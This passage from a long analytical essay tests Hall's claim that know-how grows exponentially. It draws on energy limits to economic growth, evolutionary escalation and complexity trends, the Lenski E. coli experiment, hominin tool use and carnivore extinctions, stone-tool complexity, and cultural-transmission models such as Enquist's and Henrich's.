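Murphy argues that such growth has to end. Suppose that half of all spending goes on physical goods, that their supply stops growing, and that the economy still grows tenfold per century. Physical goods would account for 5 per cent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. Food and energy would be almost free, so one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that their share of the economy must eventually stop falling, and that economic growth must then stop too. *Energy Limits to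 the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* also concludes that energy and heat limit the size of the economy, even after the world becomes carbon neutral.

Murphy's last step doesn't follow. Abbot and Malani estimate that energy accounts for about 2 per cent of the value of output. If it stays at 2 per cent, the economy can still grow, as long as people keep getting more value from each unit of energy. Murphy therefore needs to show that this value has a limit, not just that energy's share does. He gives a limit for lamps and for electric motors, which are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient. It is much less clear what the limit would be for medicine or software.

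Diminishing returns to research could also bring the heat limit closer. In a fuller model, Abbot and Malani assume that output keeps growing at its past rate and calculate how much energy this would take. The result depends heavily on f, the exponent in Jones's equation that describes how existing knowledge affects research. The economy reaches the heat limit in under 200 years if f is −0.1 but never reaches it if f is 0.1, and nobody knows f that precisely. In practice, if research became less productive, people might get richer more slowly instead of using so much more energy.

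### Moving beyond the Earth

The heat limit applies only to heat released on Earth. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* presents a model in which growth can continue only if people manage the heat. One option is to move power stations and heavy industry into space, where they could release heat over a much larger area. Balbi and Lingam think this could raise the limit, but they doubt that exponential growth could continue indefinitely even there.

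By Murphy's figures, energy use growing at 2.3 per cent a year would take just over 400 years to equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth. It would equal the Sun's entire output about 900 years later, and the output of every star in the galaxy 1,100 years after that. But light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could reach most of those stars in time.

People who spread out in every direction at a constant speed can reach a volume of space that grows with the cube of time. If resources are evenly distributed, the amount within reach after t years grows by a fraction 3/t a year. That is 3 per cent a year after a century, 0.3 per cent after a thousand years and 0.03 per cent after ten thousand.

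## Whether competition for resources makes living things more capable

Hall's argument starts before humans existed. He holds that competition for limiting resources inevitably makes living things more complex, and that their know-how grows as a result. Biologists often measure complexity by the number of different kinds of parts in an organism, such as types of cell or limb, which isn't the same as measuring capability. A modern horse has one toe on each foot, while its early ancestors had three or four, but it can presumably run much faster.

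### Energy and enemies

The American mathematician Alfred Lotka made a similar argument in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922). Living things compete for usable energy, so an organism that can capture energy its rivals miss will tend to leave more offspring. Lotka concluded that selection increases the total flow of energy through living things, as long as some usable energy remains unused.

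He added, however, that when the supply can't expand, the advantage goes to whichever organism uses its share most efficiently. A plant shaded by its neighbours, for example, might evolve to grow taller or to live on less light. Scarcity can therefore favour a simpler organism as well as a more complex one.

Stephen Giovannoni and colleagues reported in 2005 that *Pelagibacter ubique*, one of the most abundant bacteria in the sea, has only about 1,350 genes, roughly a third as many as *E. coli*, and almost no spare DNA. They argued that nutrients are so scarce in the open ocean that a cell gains by having less DNA to copy. If they are right, competition for scarce nutrients made this bacterium simpler, and Hall is wrong to say "inevitably".

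Competition can still make some organisms more capable. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij collected the best-known evidence for this from sea snails and the animals that eat them. Starting in the Jurassic period, about 200 million years ago, crabs and fish that could crush shells became much more common. Snails with loosely coiled shells then became rarer, while those with thick shells that had narrow openings and strong ribs became more common. Vermeij called this process "escalation".

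Fossil shells also show healed breaks where a snail survived an attack. In 1981 Vermeij and two colleagues found that these scars were more common in shells from the Cretaceous period onwards than in earlier ones. But a scar forms only if the attack fails, so more scars could mean that predators attacked more often, that shells got stronger, or that predators were less effective at killing snails.

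Joshua Madin and colleagues tested escalation on a much larger scale in 2006, using records of marine fossils from around the world. Predators had become a larger share of the animals over time, and so had prey that could move or burrow. But after allowing for the quality of the fossil record, the researchers found no significant link between the two groups' rises and falls. This makes arms races a less convincing explanation for trends across all marine life, though it doesn't rule them out between particular species.

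Vermeij himself thought escalation depended on resources. A thick shell or a powerful claw takes energy to build, and he linked the major bursts of escalation to times when volcanic activity made the seas warmer and richer in nutrients. His position is closer to the view that growth depends on conditions than to Hall's claim that competition is enough.

### When rivals improve together

If a cheetah and a gazelle both become 10 per cent faster, both are more capable, but the cheetah may catch no more gazelles than before. The biologist Leigh Van Valen called this the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

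Van Valen based the Red Queen hypothesis on how long groups of organisms survive. He found that, within a group such as mammals, a genus's risk of extinction hardly depended on how long it had already existed. For example, a genus that was 50 million years old was about as likely to die out in the next million years as a new one. He inferred that each species keeps adapting while its rivals keep making its surroundings worse. In 2008 Seth Finnegan and colleagues challenged the pattern using marine fossils, finding that older genera had a lower risk of extinction in most periods.

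The Red Queen is consistent with the claim that competition increases capability, but it weakens the feedback from knowledge to resources. If competing species cancel all of each other's gains, then b, the response of resources to knowledge, is zero for all of them. They can keep improving, but their improvements don't get them any more food to support larger populations.

### Complexity can spread without a push

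The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this could have happened even if evolution had no tendency towards complexity. Life began close to the minimum complexity possible for a living thing, so it had much more room to become more complex than to become simpler.

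Suppose 16 lineages start at the minimum level. At each step, half of the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except that lineages at the minimum stay there instead of moving down. After four steps, six lineages are at the minimum, four are one level above, four are two above, one is three above and one is four above. Both the average and the maximum have risen, although the minimum is still the most common level. Gould pointed out that bacteria are still the most common form of life.

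This kind of spread also slows down. In the example, the average lineage is about 7.5 levels above the minimum after 100 steps and about 15.5 after 400, so doubling the distance takes roughly four times as many steps. Complexity would then increase, but not exponentially.

The biologist Daniel McShea calls such a trend "passive". In a "driven" trend, lineages are more likely to go up than down wherever they are on the scale. In 1994 he described three ways to tell them apart:

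| What to examine | If the trend is passive | If the trend is driven |
|---|---|---|
| The simplest members of the group | They stay about as simple | They usually become more complex |
| Ancestors and descendants well above the minimum | Increases and decreases are about equally common | Increases are more common |
| A branch of the group well above the minimum | Its members spread evenly in both directions | Its members have a longer tail towards complexity |

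Bacteria's continued success suggests that the trend across all life is passive, but a single branch can behave differently. McShea compared the backbones of fossil and living mammals and found no general tendency for the bones to become more varied. But in 2008, Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills found what looks like a driven trend in crustaceans. They compared 12 pairs of groups, each made up of an ancient group and a related modern one, and the modern group had more specialised limbs in 10 or 11 of the pairs, depending on the measure.

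This doesn't show that competition drove the change. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that parts tend to become different from one another because random changes accumulate, unless selection prevents it. The crustacean comparison covered only free-living animals, and many parasites have become much simpler. The bacterium that causes leprosy, for example, lives inside a host, as *Buchnera* does in aphids. It has about 1,600 working genes and 1,100 broken ones, while its relative that causes tuberculosis has about 4,000 working ones.

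### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

Fossils rarely show what organisms were competing for, but the resource is known in an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He put the same strain of *E. coli* into 12 flasks of broth in which glucose was the limiting resource. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh broth, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out.

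The researchers freeze a sample of the bacteria every 500 generations. Because the bacteria revive when thawed, the researchers can put descendants and ancestors in the same flask and see which grow faster. A fitness of 1.5 means the descendants double 1.5 times while the ancestors double once.

In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski analysed 50,000 generations. Fitness was still rising, but ever more slowly. A power law fitted the results better than a curve with a ceiling:

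w = (1 + bt)ᵃ

Here w is fitness and t is the number of generations. With a = 0.095 and b = 0.00515, fitness reaches 1.37 after 5,000 generations and 1.70 after 50,000. If the same curve continued, fitness would reach only 2.11 after 500,000. Once t is large, each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by about 1.25.

If we treat fitness as the growing quantity, the feedback exponent is about −9.5, far below the 1 needed for exponential growth. The bacteria get better at competing, but each improvement slows the next. Wiser and colleagues explained this partly by diminishing returns, because a useful mutation helps an already fit bacterium less. Useful mutations in different bacteria also compete with each other, since these bacteria can't combine them through sex.

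Higher fitness didn't always mean greater capability. All 12 populations lost the ability to live on ribose, another sugar, within the first 2,000 generations. The flasks contained no ribose, so the loss did them no harm there.

The broth also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat it and became several times larger. Hall's argument depends on this kind of change, but the other 11 populations faced the same shortage of glucose for at least as long without evolving that ability.

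The flask experiments leave many conditions untested. The temperature and broth stay the same, and there are no predators or other species. More importantly, a population that gets better at using glucose receives no more of it the next day. Perhaps improvement would be faster if success brought in more food, or if the population kept facing new threats from enemies.

In *Host–parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), Angus Buckling and three colleagues grew a species of bacterium together with a virus that attacks it. At first the bacteria became resistant to a wider range of viruses, and the viruses could infect a wider range of bacteria. Later these ranges stopped widening, but both sides kept evolving, mainly in response to each other's latest forms.

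### How much selection can add in a generation

Selection can also add useful information to a genome only at a limited rate, which the geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated in 1961. When a useful variant spreads from a fraction p of a population to all of it, selection adds log₂(1/p) bits. The variant spreads because individuals without it die early or leave fewer offspring. The total loss from these early deaths and missing offspring is ln(1/p), however strong the selection is, and a population can sustain only so much loss per generation.

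If a variant starts in one of every 1,024 copies of a gene, its spread through the population adds log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of genetic information. The total substitution load is ln(1,024) = 6.93. At a load of 0.2 per generation, close to Kimura's estimate, the spread takes about 35 generations, so selection adds about 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura estimated that our ancestors had gained around 100 million bits in this way since the Cambrian explosion.

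Sex may let selection add information to a genome much faster. In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay modelled a population in which half the offspring survive. He found that selection could add at most about one bit per generation without sex. With sex, the maximum rises roughly with the square root of the number of sites in the genome, because shuffling genes produces some offspring with many good variants at once. If each of 10,000 sites is equally likely to be right or wrong, individuals have 5,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the best half raises the average by about 40 in one generation. But this assumes that every site matters equally and works independently, which is rarely true of real genes.

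Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, found that the information a population gains per generation can't exceed the cost of selection multiplied by the population's size. This limit holds for many kinds of selection, mutation and recombination, and in a large population it can be far above Kimura's. They also showed that it takes much less selection to maintain information spread thinly over many genes than to maintain the same amount by keeping one particular gene fixed in the right form.

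This supports Hall's view that the genetic stage was slow. A book of 600,000 letters contains about 600,000 bits, by the common estimate of one bit per letter of English. At Kimura's rate, selection would need about two million generations to add that much to a genome, though a bit of prose may be much less useful than a bit of DNA.

But these limits don't support exponential growth during that stage. Kimura's rate doesn't rise as the genome accumulates information, so it allows only linear growth. The feedback exponent would be only 0.5 on MacKay's assumptions, even if the genome lengthened in proportion to its useful information. Hledík and colleagues' limit would allow exponential growth if genetic improvements kept making the population proportionally larger, but that isn't evidence that such growth happened.

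### Did tool users displace Africa's large carnivores?

Hall also applies his argument to hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees, and claims that hominins with tools displaced East Africa's large carnivores. The carnivores certainly declined. Werdelin and Lewis (2013), in *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness*, counted the carnivore species heavier than about 21.5 kilograms and compared their teeth. In the table, the variety of teeth is the area the species cover on a chart of dental features, with the oldest period set at 100.

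| Period | Large carnivore species | Variety of teeth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 3 million years ago | 19 | 100 |
| 3 to 2.5 million years ago | 17 | 67 |
| 2.5 to 2 million years ago | 15 | 76 |
| 2 to 1.5 million years ago | 15 | 39 |
| Today | 6 | 1.5 |

Variety fell by nearly 99 per cent, while the number of species fell by about two-thirds, because a few unusual animals can account for much of the area used to measure variety. Bears, giant otters and other large omnivores disappeared. The six remaining species include the lion, leopard and cheetah, whose teeth are very similar.

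The dates are also imprecise. Werdelin and Lewis used periods of half a million years because shorter ones would have contained too few fossils. They left out the last 1.5 million years, when the fossil record is worse. The number of species fell from 15 to 6 in that time, so the table can't show whether *Homo erectus*, our own species or a change in climate caused the decline.

East Africa was becoming drier and more open, with marked steps around 2.8, 1.7 and 1 million years ago. Werdelin and Lewis consider this change as good an explanation for the early loss of omnivores as competition from hominins. They think hominins are more likely to have caused the later loss of specialised meat-eaters such as sabretooths, because the drying around 2.8 million years ago would have taken too long to affect them. However, the later dry steps were much closer in time to those extinctions.

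Werdelin later worked on a more direct test. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) estimated extinction rates over the last four million years from 279 fossil finds. The rate for large carnivores rose as hominin brains grew and as forests shrank. Temperature and rainfall didn't explain the rise. But brain size and forest cover changed so closely together that the fossils alone couldn't show which mattered.

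The researchers therefore looked at how large carnivores' share of carnivore species varies with climate and forest in Africa today. From this they estimated that past changes in climate should have left that share almost constant. In North America, which also lost forest, the share of large species rose from 34–37 per cent to 42–43 per cent. Extinctions of small carnivores did not rise in East Africa, which is what we would expect if hominins were taking food mainly from large ones.

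This makes a reasonable but inconclusive case for hominins. We can't infer from the six surviving species how bears and sabretooths would have coped with drier country. The evidence on small carnivores is also weaker than it looks because, as Werdelin and Lewis point out, excavators have sieved for small bones at only a few sites. Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2020), in *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens*, reviewed the debate and found "no compelling empirical evidence" that early hominins had reduced the diversity of Africa's animals. They argued that the case for hominins relied on problematic analyses and looked much weaker in the context of long-term environmental change.

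Even if hominins were responsible, stone tools may not have mattered at first. Faurby and colleagues found that the link with brain size probably ran through the whole four million years, but the oldest known stone tools are only about 3.3 million years old. The evidence for this early start was only moderately strong statistically. They suggest that hominins began by scavenging and by driving predators away from their kills, perhaps with thorny branches.

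Other researchers think that hominins were already hunting for themselves by the time of early *Homo*. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* argues from animal bones that they could hunt small and medium-sized prey, and *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo* concludes that 1.84 million years ago they reached carcasses before other predators had stripped the meat. Both papers connect this with the decline of the carnivores, but they rely on existing studies for the decline itself. Hominins could still be eaten by carnivores much later. *Pleistocene Hominins as a Resource for Carnivores* describes a thigh bone from Morocco, about 500,000 years old, with a carnivore's tooth marks, though the animal may have scavenged the body.

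### Did better tools decide which hominins survived?

Hall also claims that hominins with better tools outcompeted the rest. For a long time, archaeologists assumed that only our own genus, *Homo*, made stone tools. In 1959 Mary Leakey found a skull of *Paranthropus*, a hominin with a small brain and huge teeth, among stone tools at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. Her husband Louis declared that *Paranthropus* had made the tools. After they found a larger-brained hominin nearby, he decided that it was more likely the toolmaker and that the *Paranthropus* had been an intruder or a victim.

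The anthropologist John Hawks argues that the evidence doesn't favour *Homo*. He plotted the African sites where hominin fossils and tools occur together, drawing mostly on a review by Sandrine Prat, and found *Paranthropus* and *Homo* equally well represented. At the two oldest sites with Oldowan tools, which are simple stone flakes and cores, the only hominin fossils found with them resemble *Paranthropus*. *Paranthropus* also had hands capable of making tools. At Swartkrans in South Africa, where its fossils greatly outnumber those of *Homo*, some hominins used pieces of bone to dig up bulbs or break into termite mounds.

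A fossil found beside a tool doesn't prove who made the tool, as Leakey's change of mind showed. Even if *Paranthropus* made some tools, *Homo* might have made better ones. More demanding methods of working stone appeared in East Africa about 1.8 million years ago, around the time of *Homo erectus*. But *Paranthropus* survived there for roughly another 600,000 years, so if the new tools gave *Homo* a decisive advantage, it took effect very slowly.

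A much later case is even harder to reconcile with Hall's view. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa between about 335,000 and 236,000 years ago and had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. A skull of about the same age from Florisbad, also in South Africa, held a brain of about 1,280 cubic centimetres. Dusseldorp and Lombard (2021), in *Constraining the Likely Technological Niches of Late Middle Pleistocene Hominins*, conclude that early *Homo sapiens* regularly relied on tools, while *H. naledi* probably didn't depend on them, although it may sometimes have used them to get extra food.

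The ecological principle of competitive exclusion could explain how *H. naledi* survived alongside larger-brained hominins. Under this principle, two species can't coexist for long in the same place if they need the same resources, but they can if they live in sufficiently different ways. *H. naledi* may have lasted because it wasn't competing for most of what the larger-brained hominins wanted. All hominins except *Homo sapiens* eventually died out, and *Homo sapiens* depends on tools more than any other animal does. That fits Hall's claim, but we can't tell from a single survivor whether tools, numbers, disease or luck made the difference.

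## Whether human know-how accumulated at a rising rate in prehistory

If Hall is right about the stores of knowledge, know-how should have grown faster once people could inherit it through culture as well as genes. Most of the evidence comes from stone tools, because they provide by far the longest record of what early humans could do.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date the start of cumulative culture, which is know-how built up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. They counted the different steps in making each kind of tool, such as striking a stone core with a hard hammer or turning the core to find a better edge.

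Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, had used the same method in an earlier version of the study. He listed 33 possible steps and looked for them in published descriptions of 56 ways of making tools, from Kenya 3.3 million years ago to Hawaii about 200 years ago. Each step counted once, however often the toolmaker repeated it. He compared the totals with three baselines for what is possible without cumulative culture:

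- Chimpanzees in Ivory Coast crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which makes two steps.
- Experimenters who struck flakes from randomly chosen parts of a core produced some surprisingly elaborate shapes, in up to five steps.
- Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo make brush-tipped probes for catching termites, in six steps.

The 2024 study's baselines also included tools made by people with no experience of working stone. According to Scientific American, tools from before 1.8 million years ago took two to four steps to make, well within the baselines. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives four to seven steps for tools made between then and about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 for later ones. Paige and Perreault concluded that cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago.

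Whether cumulative culture is 600,000 or 1.8 million years old depends partly on whether one step above the highest baseline is enough to count. In 2022 Paige had put the first tools above the baselines at about 1.8 million years ago, because toolmakers at Nyabusosi in Uganda used seven steps and the highest baseline was six.

The longest sequences in Paige's sample can also show whether growth sped up. The table gives the doubling time that each increase implies.

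| Period | Longest sequence | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 steps to 7 | 830,000 years |
| 1.8 million to 500,000 years ago | 7 steps to 9 | 3.6 million years |
| 500,000 to 10,000 years ago | 9 steps to 19 | 450,000 years |

Growth slowed for more than a million years before it sped up, which fits neither steady exponential growth nor steady acceleration. The median number of steps in making a tool followed a different pattern. It was five before about 770,000 years ago, ten from then until 12,000 years ago, and 11.5 since.

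The method also limits how long measured growth can continue, because no sequence can have more than 33 steps. The longest sequence in the sample has 19 steps and was used to make blades in Finland about 10,000 years ago. No later tool in the sample took more steps. By then people were starting to apply their ingenuity to farming, pottery and eventually metal, which a count of stone-working steps doesn't include.

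Other measures give different rates of growth. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* measures complexity by how many levels of a task depend on one another. Striking a simple early flake has four levels, and striking one with the later handaxe makers' methods has six. The number of levels therefore rose by only 50% over roughly two million years.

### How missing evidence can look like acceleration

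Paige had only 12 toolmaking sequences from before about 770,000 years ago and 44 from later. That is one per 210,000 years in the early period and one per 17,500 years in the later one. If early toolmakers had a complex tradition that lasted 10,000 years, archaeologists could easily have missed it.

Suppose that one site in 20 preserves an unusually complex tradition, whatever its date. A sample of 12 sites then has a 46 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 44 has a 90 per cent chance. If the smaller sample were the older one, the record would probably seem to show progress even though complex traditions had not become more common.

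Paige tested this by estimating when the longest sequences started growing faster. Using all the data, he found a 90 per cent probability that the change came between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. He then randomly removed most of the later sites, so that both periods had equally thin coverage, and allowed for errors in the dates and counts. This widened the range to between 3.39 million years ago and the present, nearly the whole record. The most likely dates were still in the last million years, so a recent speed-up remains plausible, but better preservation could explain part of the apparent change.

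The loss of old sites can produce an even more misleading curve. If people had always created sites at the same rate, and erosion destroyed half of the remaining sites every 100,000 years, the number of surviving sites would double every 100,000 years towards the present, exactly like exponential growth. In 2009 Todd Surovell and colleagues estimated from volcanic deposits that the risk of destruction is highest when a deposit is young and falls as it gets older. With that pattern of loss, the number of surviving sites would grow by a larger percentage in each successive period, so a steady history would seem to accelerate. Lists of milestones have a similar bias towards the present.

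Most of what people made was probably not stone. Stibbard-Hawkes, in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, examined the possessions of three modern African hunter-gatherer groups. Few of the objects they made from local materials had parts likely to last, and tools for preparing food or working materials were more likely to leave a trace than other objects. These groups are as capable of symbolic thought as anyone else, but would leave very little evidence of it. Archaeologists who date the beginning of art or ritual from the oldest surviving beads may therefore be dating only when people began to use durable materials for these purposes.

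### Hundreds of thousands of years with the same tools

Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues (2025), in *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin*, reported stone tools from three layers at Namorotukunan in Kenya, dated to 2.75, 2.58 and 2.44 million years ago. The region became drier and its climate more variable, but over roughly 300,000 years the toolmakers kept choosing particular kinds of rock and making sharp flakes in much the same way.

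A later and even longer standstill occurred at Olorgesailie, also in Kenya, where SciTechDaily reports that early humans relied on handaxes for 700,000 years, or about 28,000 generations, with no major change in how they lived. By about 320,000 years ago, people there were making smaller tools, including points for projectiles, and getting materials from distant groups. Richard Potts, who leads the research there, thinks that unstable water supplies and vegetation made these innovations worthwhile. However, erosion has removed the layers covering about 180,000 years around the time of the change, so a gradual transition could look sudden.

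People invented other things during the long age of handaxes, so handaxes at one site don't show that invention had stopped everywhere. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, lists several African innovations from this period: systematic bone toolmaking by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago, controlled fire by 780,000 years ago, and building with wood by at least 400,000 years ago. At Jaljulia in Israel, late handaxe makers also struck carefully prepared flakes from some of their handaxes, which *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* treats as evidence of cumulative culture.

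Even so, the standstills are a serious problem for Hall. These toolmakers competed for food, and some had a very long time to improve their tools. They don't seem to have forgotten how to make tools. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between early African sites long enough to suggest that the knowledge had disappeared. So knowledge could evidently last without growing. People may not even have passed it on continuously, since modern people who have never seen stone-working can discover basic flaking by themselves.

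### Enquist's model of growth and loss

In 2008 Magnus Enquist and three colleagues asked what would make culture grow exponentially. The simplest version of their model is:

dx/dt = c − λx

Here x is the number of things people know how to do. Each generation invents c new things and loses a fraction λ of what it knows. If c is ten and λ is 2 per cent, x levels off at 500, where losses equal inventions. If people copy everything perfectly and so lose nothing, x keeps growing, but only linearly, by ten per generation.

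Exponential growth requires existing culture to help people invent more. Adding a term for this gives:

dx/dt = c + δx − λx

If δ is 3 per cent and the rate of forgetting, λ, is 2 per cent, culture eventually grows by 1 per cent per generation and doubles about every 70 generations. If λ rises to 4 per cent, culture instead levels off at 1,000.

In the model, a better store of knowledge speeds up growth by reducing forgetting. Halving λ from 2 per cent to 1 per cent doubles the growth rate, from 1 per cent to 2 per cent per generation, but even a perfect memory can't raise it above 3 per cent. If each of Hall's stores only reduced forgetting, their combined effect would have a limit, so lasting acceleration would also require δ to keep rising.

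There are good reasons to think δ is above zero. Sterelny (2023), in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, gives the example of string. People who make string for snares can also use it for nets, bags, bows and fire drills. A group that recognises many plants is also more likely to know one that makes good glue. But these examples don't show that δ was larger than λ, or that δ stayed constant.

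Enquist and his colleagues supported the claim of exponential growth with historical counts of things such as scientific discoveries and musical works. *Complexity and technological evolution* objects that a rising count of important contributions doesn't show that technology is becoming more complex. These counts also come from societies with writing, so they provide little evidence about prehistory.

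The African evidence suggests that λ could be high. *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity* (Sterelny and Hiscock, 2025) describes many regional innovations that lasted some thousands of years and then vanished. From about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago, for example, people at Varsche River in South Africa made flasks from ostrich eggs and heated stone in a distinctive way before working it. Their tools then became more like those at other sites in the region. We can't tell whether people forgot these methods or stopped needing them.

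### Henrich's model and the Tasmanians

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, proposed in 2004 that small groups lose difficult skills because learners rarely copy an expert perfectly. In his model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous one. Most do worse, but a few improve on what they copied, through luck or insight. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

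−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, and β measures how much learners vary. A larger group is more likely to include someone who beats the expert, and the next generation can copy that person.

Suppose β is 1. A skill with α of 7 has a break-even group size of about 620 people, so a group of 4,000 would keep improving it. A harder skill with α of 9 has a break-even size of about 4,550, so the same group would slowly lose it. A group can therefore keep its simple skills while its difficult ones decline.

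In this model, the skill of a constant population above the break-even size improves by the same amount in each generation. A tenfold increase in population adds only 2.3β to that amount. More people therefore help much less than in Kremer's model, in which ten times as many people find ten times as many ideas.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At European contact, its population of perhaps 4,000 had one of the simplest toolkits recorded for any society, with about two dozen kinds of item. Excavations show that their ancestors made bone tools and ate plenty of scaly fish, but both disappear from the record between about 4,000 and 3,500 years ago. Henrich argued that the population was too small to maintain its harder skills once it lost contact with the mainland.

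Critics have questioned almost every part of this explanation:

- Some of the missing technology may never have reached Tasmania. Boomerangs and spear-throwers, for example, may have spread on the mainland only after the sea had risen.
- The Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them a better return. They still dived for shellfish and probably began to use bark canoes to reach offshore islands.
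- Ian Gilligan has argued that bone points were for sewing warm clothes, which people needed less after the ice age. This explains the earlier decline better than the last few points, which people made thousands of years after the climate had warmed.
- British colonists destroyed Tasmanian society within a few decades of settling there in 1803, so written lists of its tools are probably incomplete.

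The timing is also awkward for Henrich's model, because the clearest losses came at least 6,000 years after the island was isolated. The model allows slow decline, but nobody has measured α or β for fishing or bone-working. Without those numbers, the model is as consistent with a population of 4,000 keeping a skill as with losing it.

### Do larger groups have more tools?

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the link in 2010 with ten island societies in the Pacific. They compared tools for fishing and other marine foraging because the islands had broadly similar marine resources. The tool descriptions dated from around the time of early European contact. They also classed each society's contact with other islands as high or low.

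| Society | Population | Contact | Kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | High | 33 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | High | 19 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 |

A straight line fitted to these figures, with both scales logarithmic, gives about 21 per cent more kinds of tool for each doubling of population. Four of the five high-contact societies are above the line, and four of the five low-contact ones are below it. This is what we would expect from Henrich's model, but ten societies are a small sample, and Hawaii strongly influences the line. The cause may also run the other way, because people with more tools may catch more fish and so support a larger population.

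Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because researchers choose the group size. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked 366 men to play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Every player first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made one of the two in each of 15 rounds. Between rounds, players could learn from the rest of their group. Larger groups lost less of the original knowledge, improved their tools more often and were more likely to keep both tools in use.

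But having more people to copy doesn't always help. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and colleagues had 543 people make paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four people from the previous "generation". Flight distances improved only when people saw one person's planes. Those who saw more people's planes had better designs available, but perhaps found it harder to remember and copy the best one.

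In a 2016 rebuttal, Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued that population size doesn't explain past changes in cultural complexity. They objected mainly to the assumption that everyone copies the best expert. If children in Henrich's model copy only their parents, the term with N disappears, so group size doesn't directly affect average skill. Henrich and others replied that children often learn first from their parents and later copy the most successful people they know. Even a little of this later copying would restore some effect of group size, though a weaker one.

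Vaesen and colleagues also pointed to the mixed evidence from real societies. Most studies of recent hunter-gatherers have found that climate and the risk of food shortages predict toolkits better than population does. In 2013, however, Mark Collard and colleagues found a link between population and toolkits among farmers and herders. Group size may therefore matter more for societies with complicated technology than for the small, mobile groups people lived in for most of prehistory.

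### Connections between groups

The size of one camp or island may matter less than how many other groups its people meet. Sterelny and Hiscock report that a typical hunter-gatherer sees hundreds of people making tools in a lifetime, because people visit and move between camps. They argue that larger and better-connected groups keep innovations more reliably. They also argue that such networks don't depend only on brain size, since names, stories and styles of dress help people keep track of one another.

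However, groups sometimes do better when their members are only partly connected. In 2016 Derex and Boyd compared groups of equal size in another computer game. When everyone could see everyone else's work, they quickly copied the same good solution and stopped exploring others. Partly separated groups found a wider range of solutions and later combined them into better ones that the fully connected groups never reached.

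Real hunter-gatherer networks may have a similar advantage. Andrea Migliano and colleagues (2020) used wireless sensors to record who spent time together among the Agta of the Philippines, then simulated the spread of inventions through that network. Inventions accumulated faster there than in a simulated network where everyone had contact with everyone else. The inventions were imaginary, so the study shows that such a network could speed up the accumulation of inventions, but not what the Agta or their ancestors invented.

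If know-how depended on contact between groups, it could have grown quickly when they met regularly and stalled or shrunk when drought or rising seas separated them. That pattern would fit the many short-lived innovations of African prehistory better than a constant growth rate. But archaeologists rarely know how often ancient groups met, so they can't treat every burst of invention as proof of contact.

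### Did memory devices make farming possible?

Hall claims that songlines and monuments such as Göbekli Tepe, in south-eastern Turkey, were memory devices that made farming possible. Songlines are routes across Australia that Aboriginal people remember through songs and stories about the places along them. Each place can also remind a singer about water, plants, animals or law.

The Australian researcher Lynne Kelly developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Knowledge and Power in Prehistoric Societies* (2015). She compared songlines with the beaded memory boards of the Luba people in central Africa, and with the Greek and Roman orators' method of remembering speeches by imagining a walk through a building. She suggested that when people settled down and stopped visiting distant places, they built monuments such as Stonehenge as a new set of locations for remembering what they knew.

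There is reasonable evidence that such methods help memory. Sterelny and Hiscock, citing Kelly's work, say that people without writing use many technologies to support memory and navigation. David Reser and colleagues (2021) taught some of 76 medical students an Aboriginal technique that linked a list of words to a story and a place. The technique improved their recall, but the study was too small to show clearly that it worked better than the Greek and Roman method.

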